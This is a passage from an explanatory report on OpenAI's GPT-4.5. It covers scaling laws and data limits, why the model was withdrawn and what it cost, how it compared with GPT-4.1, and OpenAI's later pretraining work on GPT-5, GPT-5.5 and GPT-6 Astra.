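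The team also suggested why further pretraining keeps producing gains but requires more and more compute. The frequency of useful concepts in the world's data follows a power law, with a few appearing often and most appearing rarely. A small training run is enough to learn the common ones, but further gains depend on learning rarer ones. That would fit GPT-4.5's large improvement on obscure factual questions, though nobody in the video presented an experiment testing this explanation.

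A measure of compression only works if the test text was not in the model's training data. A model trained on most of the internet may have memorised public exams, and a training change that improves memory would then look like a gain in intelligence. OpenAI's best safeguard was to test on its own internal code, which it knew was not online. The researchers joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). The figures Pachocki published in 2026 also come from OpenAI's codebase, so the company came to use this measure publicly too. The measure is narrow because it tests how well a model predicts one company's software.

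### Running short of data

The team's most important statement about the future was that, starting with GPT-4.5, the work had become much more data-bound "for some aspects of the data", meaning that the supply of useful text was now the constraint. Through GPT-4, computing power had largely limited what OpenAI could train. Altman said OpenAI was no longer "compute-constrained", which in Deciphr AI's notes applies to the best models it could produce. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* took the remark to mean that the company had stopped struggling for computing power, which would be odd only weeks after it ran out of GPUs. OpenAI could lack chips to serve its users and still have more training compute than good data to use it on.

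According to reports cited by tmychow, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. If a developer takes half a step up from GPT-4, a tenfold increase in compute, and divides it evenly between a larger model and more data, each grows about 3.2 times. The half step would then take about 41 trillion tokens, and a full step 130 trillion. OpenAI may have divided the increase differently, but the supply of good human writing doesn't triple each time a developer gets ten times the compute.

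Kaplan's formula assumes that data is never the bottleneck. A developer that runs out of data can make the model larger or repeat the same text, but it shouldn't expect the full 11% from the next tenfold increase. So even if Chen is right that GPT-4.5 brought the "same returns", the model after it may not. In the video, the team acknowledged that although the transformer, the type of neural network behind the GPT models, uses data very productively, there is a limit to how deep an insight it can draw from a given amount.

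Selsam did not think this meant that progress would stop. He said researchers everywhere had spent decades getting more out of each calculation, and small gains had added up. Work on getting more out of each piece of data was only beginning, and he expected the same pattern, "10% here, 20% there". He thought it would be foolish to predict a wall without a reason. Thirteen successive improvements of 20% would compound to a more than tenfold gain. People also learn from vastly less text than any language model, so much better data efficiency is clearly possible. It was still uncertain whether and how soon researchers would find those improvements, and Selsam, who forecast that they would, had the job of looking for them.

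Lockwood, who specialises in supercomputing, heard the same conversation and was sceptical. He called GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" and took the data-bound remark as an admission that more GPUs don't bring a proportional gain in quality. But scaling laws never predicted a proportional gain, as the table shows. His other evidence was that Altman stopped talking about superintelligence arriving soon after GPT-4.5 launched, but that tells us more about OpenAI's publicity than about its loss curves.

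Lockwood had a stronger case about the value of lower loss. The team said that it could predict test loss, but it called the way lower loss turns into greater intelligence mysterious. It credited GPT-4.5's common sense and grasp of nuance to a small further drop in loss, and said that nobody had predicted those particular abilities. A company can therefore use a scaling law to predict loss correctly and still not know whether customers will notice the difference or pay for it.

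Later loss figures are relevant to Selsam's warning about predicting walls. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's published models. Loss on the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pretraining at OpenAI did not hit a wall after GPT-4.5, although a chart of loss by date cannot separate the effect of better use of data from that of more compute.

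## Why did OpenAI withdraw GPT-4.5, and what did it pretrain next?

OpenAI warned on launch day that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in the API. Less than seven weeks later, on 14 April 2025, it announced in the post introducing GPT-4.1 that it would switch GPT-4.5 off for developers on 14 July. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its public list of retired models, gives GPT-4.1 as the recommended replacement. Three months was fairly long notice for a research preview, since OpenAI's current policy allows it to retire preview models with about two weeks' notice.

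OpenAI's main stated reason for withdrawing GPT-4.5 was that GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost and latency. It described GPT-4.5 as an experiment with "a large, compute-intensive model" from which it had learned a lot. It also wanted the computing power for other things. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone writing as OpenAI linked the decision to the launch-day warning and to "the development of next-generation models". Both reasons concern the cost of running the model, and neither implies that the larger pretraining run had failed to improve it.

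### What one request cost

Developers pay for the tokens they send and, at a higher rate, for the tokens the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists rates of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with 2,000 input tokens (a few pages of text) and 500 output tokens cost $0.15 for the input and $0.075 for the output.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the request |
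|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $75.00 | $150.00 | $0.225 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | $0.010 |
| GPT-4.1 | $2.00 | $8.00 | $0.008 |

The request cost 28 times as much on GPT-4.5 as on GPT-4.1. A developer with a million such requests a month would have paid $225,000 instead of $8,000.

These are prices, and OpenAI did not publish what each model cost to run. The gap in running costs may have been smaller than 28 to 1, because OpenAI was short of GPUs when it launched GPT-4.5 and could have set a high price partly to limit demand.

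### How GPT-4.1 compared

OpenAI published scores for both models in the GPT-4.1 post. The table shows a selection.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 54.6% | 38.0% |
| Aider polyglot, diff format (editing code) | 52.9% | 44.9% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 48.1% | 36.7% |
| OpenAI-MRCR (finding the right passage in a long text) | 57.2% | 38.5% |
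| GPQA (science) | 66.3% | 69.5% |
| OpenAI's instruction-following test, hard prompts | 49.1% | 54.0% |
| Graphwalks (following links through a long text) | 61.7% | 72.3% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | $176,000 | $186,000 |

In its full comparison, OpenAI gave scores for both models on 24 measures. GPT-4.5 did better on 16, GPT-4.1 did better on seven, and they tied on one. That count overstates GPT-4.5's advantage, because six of its leads were smaller than one percentage point and some of the measures are variants of the same test. Still, GPT-4.5 was at least as good as its replacement on most of the measures. The phrase "many key capabilities" was accurate, but a developer could easily have taken it to mean nearly all of them.

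GPT-4.1's biggest leads were in coding and in retrieving passages from long texts, and OpenAI had trained it specifically for both. OpenAI had also worked on instruction following, where GPT-4.1 improved greatly on GPT-4o but did not beat GPT-4.5 on any test. Targeted training could therefore make a much cheaper model better than GPT-4.5 in the areas that mattered most to paying developers, though the larger model kept some of its general advantages.

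OpenAI wrote in the post that GPT-4.1 had beaten GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by 26.6 percentage points, but the two scores in its own table differ by 16.6. The text probably overstates the lead, because GPT-4.5 had also scored 38.0% at its launch. GPT-4.1's score leaves out 23 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI could not run on its systems. If those count as failures, the score falls to 52.1%.

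### Developers' objections and the end in ChatGPT

Developers on the forum mostly objected that benchmarks didn't measure what they valued in GPT-4.5. One found GPT-4.1 better than GPT-4o but "far from 4.5-preview", and concluded, "I guess size matters". Another, who used GPT-4.5 to mark students' physics and maths answers, thought it was the best at handling complex instructions while keeping an encouraging tone. A third wrote, "I don't need 'better' coding, I need better zero shot understanding", meaning the ability to understand a request without examples.

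The complaints grew in June, when OpenAI emailed a reminder of the withdrawal. A co-founder of Raindrop.AI, which makes monitoring software for AI products, used GPT-4.5 and o3 more than any other models and called the decision "tragic" (VentureBeat, 2025). Another user asked what the purpose of the model had been "all along".

People who post about a model's retirement are likely to be the ones who will miss it, so these reactions don't show how many developers preferred GPT-4.5. Several of the people posting offered to pay more, but OpenAI did not accept. That fits the explanation that OpenAI needed the chips more than the revenue, although it may also have wanted to avoid reserving machines for a model with few users.

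GPT-4.5 lasted almost a year longer in ChatGPT. In its release notes of 28 May 2026, OpenAI told paying subscribers that it would retire the model on 27 June, 16 months after the launch. It said it was retiring older models "with limited usage" to serve its newer ones better. By then, subscribers could reach GPT-4.5 only through the model settings, which must have reduced its use. GPT-4.5 still outlasted its replacement, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT on 13 February.

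### The promise about writing

When OpenAI announced the API withdrawal, it promised to carry GPT-4.5's "creativity, writing quality, humor, and nuance" into future API models. Two of its leaders have explained why that promise has been hard to keep. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Mark Chen said in June 2026 that reinforcement learning works best where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. Two experts can disagree completely about a piece of creative writing, so there is no reliable reward to train on.

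Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had made the same point that spring in an interview with Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said that a poem is much harder to grade than a mathematical proof, and that OpenAI has therefore "had less ability to teach the AI" in that area. He expected this to change as models became better at grading. After GPT-4.5, then, OpenAI put most of its new effort into the kind of training least suited to preserving what the model's admirers liked.

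The evidence about the results is limited and unfavourable. The newsletter Natural 20 (2026) reported that Matt Shumer, who reviewed GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, called it "a regression" for writing. The episode notes to Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, a joint interview with Altman and Brockman from about the same time, mention a forthcoming model that is "allegedly better at writing". OpenAI's release notes for 2026 describe several improvements to everyday prose, such as fewer teasing follow-up lines in March and fewer bullet-heavy answers in May. But those changes corrected faults in the newer models, and OpenAI did not compare the results with GPT-4.5.

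### A smaller training run for GPT-5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, less than a month after the API shutdown. In September, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT had used more than the one before. The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total including experiments probably rose, since its projected spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

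Epoch AI illustrated its reasoning with round numbers, supposing that OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. The reasoning methods that appeared in 2024 allowed a developer to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, so $20 million for pretraining and the same $2 million for post-training would be enough, a total of $22 million instead of $202 million. Epoch AI stressed that the real saving was uncertain and varied between benchmarks.

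OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training and got an even stronger model, but Epoch AI thought OpenAI lacked the time. Reasoning training takes many experiments, which run more slowly on a larger model, and it needs suitable problems, which take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thought the lower cost of serving a smaller model might also have been a motive, but was unsure how much it mattered.

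Epoch AI did not expect the smaller runs to continue. It cited an estimate that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. If that training starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it reaches 10% after four months and 100% after eight. After that, a developer can no longer scale up post-training without greatly increasing its total compute. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

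OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute, so this is an outside inference, though it is consistent with Bob McGrew's advice to spend the compute on reasoning in 2025. Epoch AI also noted that if OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, some of the larger model's compute arguably counts toward GPT-5's total.

### Renewed work on pretraining

OpenAI was already returning to pretraining when GPT-5 came out. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, published on 1 December 2025, Chen said he and Jakub Pachocki had spent the last half year "supercharging our pre-training efforts". That puts the start at around May or June, while developers were still moving their software off GPT-4.5. Chen also described "building that muscle of pre-training" and assembling a strong team for it.

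Asked about Google's Gemini 3, which had been released a few days before the interview, he said that OpenAI could go "head-to-head with Gemini 3 easily on pre-training". He offered no measurements, and as research chief he had an obvious reason to sound confident just after a rival had launched a strong model. But his account of where OpenAI had put its people makes it unlikely that the company had given up on pretraining.

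A few weeks before the resulting model's release, Brockman told Kantrowitz that the model, codenamed Spud, was "a new base, as a new pretrain", and contained "maybe two years worth of research". Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI still needed big training runs if models could improve through use. Brockman answered that the stages of building a model multiply each other. He said a better base model learns faster and makes fewer mistakes during reinforcement learning, so improving pretraining makes every later stage easier.

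Brockman also explained why OpenAI would not simply build the biggest model it could. Until about two years earlier, he said, the company had concentrated on raw pretraining ability and thought less about running the finished model. But it has to run the model constantly during reinforcement learning and then for every customer, so it looks for the best combination of intelligence and cost, which may mean a smaller model than its hardware would allow. He didn't mention GPT-4.5 here, but his explanation fairly describes what had gone wrong with it commercially.

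### Was GPT-5.5 the first new base model since GPT-4.5?

OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. A headline in The Next Web called it the company's "first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5", and the article repeats the phrase without attributing it to OpenAI. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) focuses on the model's capabilities, speed and low token use. Brockman's "new pretrain" is the closest company statement, and he did not say that it was the first since GPT-4.5.

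Two facts suggest that the headline oversimplifies the history. GPT-4.1's knowledge ended in June 2024, eight months later than GPT-4.5's, so OpenAI must have trained GPT-4.1 on newer text, either from scratch or by continuing to train an existing model. When Kantrowitz asked why OpenAI's models had improved so sharply in December 2025, Brockman said "a lot of it is about the better base models". The headline could still be right if OpenAI made those earlier improvements without a complete retraining.

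OpenAI has not published GPT-5.5's size either. It wrote that "larger, more capable models are often slower to serve" but that GPT-5.5 generated tokens as quickly as GPT-5.4, which suggests but does not confirm that GPT-5.5 is larger. Outsiders usually guess the size from the price. OpenAI doubled its prices from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, to $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and some observers have inferred that GPT-5.5 is roughly as large as GPT-4.5.

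At those rates, the request in the price table would cost 2.5 cents, a ninth of what it cost with GPT-4.5, not counting reasoning tokens. GPT-5.5 may not be smaller than GPT-4.5 despite the lower price, because OpenAI trained and served it on Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, Nvidia said its new chips cut the cost per token by up to 35 times. A model of GPT-4.5's size might well have become affordable to serve within 14 months.

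In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Yann Dubois, who co-leads one of OpenAI's post-training teams, gave another reason to build larger models. A larger model does more computation for each token and usually needs fewer reasoning tokens to reach an answer. Natural 20 reported that Brockman put the saving over GPT-5.4 at about 40% of output tokens for the same coding task. With the price per token doubled, customers would pay about 20% more for the output (2 × 0.6 = 1.2) and get a better result. How much of the saving came from pretraining is unknown, because OpenAI had also trained the model to abandon unpromising lines of reasoning sooner.

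Dubois could not discuss how OpenAI had pretrained GPT-5.5, but he said that about two years earlier he had thought pretraining was starting to hit a wall. He now believed that the field had not quite reached the "data wall", because companies had found ways around the shortage of internet text. He said that synthetic data, which models generate, can work well when data is limited. His view is some evidence against the more pessimistic reading of the GPT-4.5 team's remark about being data-bound, though he based much of that view on the prices and performance of Anthropic's models.

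Pachocki's comment on the GPT-5.5 launch call attracted more attention. According to Natural 20, he called the last two years "surprisingly slow" and expected "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". Those two years included GPT-4.5 and the rise of reasoning models, so his remark was not about pretraining in particular.

In June, Chen told Latent Space that he strongly disagreed with the claim that pretraining was dead. He said people had predicted a limit many times, and better engineering or a new research idea had always got past it. He also said that scaling laws had held for "almost 10 orders of magnitude" and that he saw no reason for them to stop. That record leaves open McGrew's question of whether the next tenfold increase is worth its price.

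### GPT-6 Astra and Epoch AI's forecast

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether the model was a new pretrain. Brockman declined to discuss its internal details or architecture, but said it was "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" and that much of the compute went into safety and alignment.

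Training compute depends on the number of GPUs, how fast they are, how efficiently the run uses them and how long it lasts. Outside estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute are around 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each GPU does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a reasonable assumption for Nvidia's older H100 chips, then 100,000 of them would do 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> a second and match GPT-4.5's training compute in roughly two to three months. Newer chips would need less time.

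Epoch AI's forecast is therefore probably correct, since large training runs often last for months and OpenAI had newer chips by 2026, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. The forecast was about total training compute, so it could be right even if most of the increase went into reinforcement learning and OpenAI pretrained Astra with no more compute than it used for GPT-4.5. Brockman did not say which stage of training used the 100,000 GPUs.
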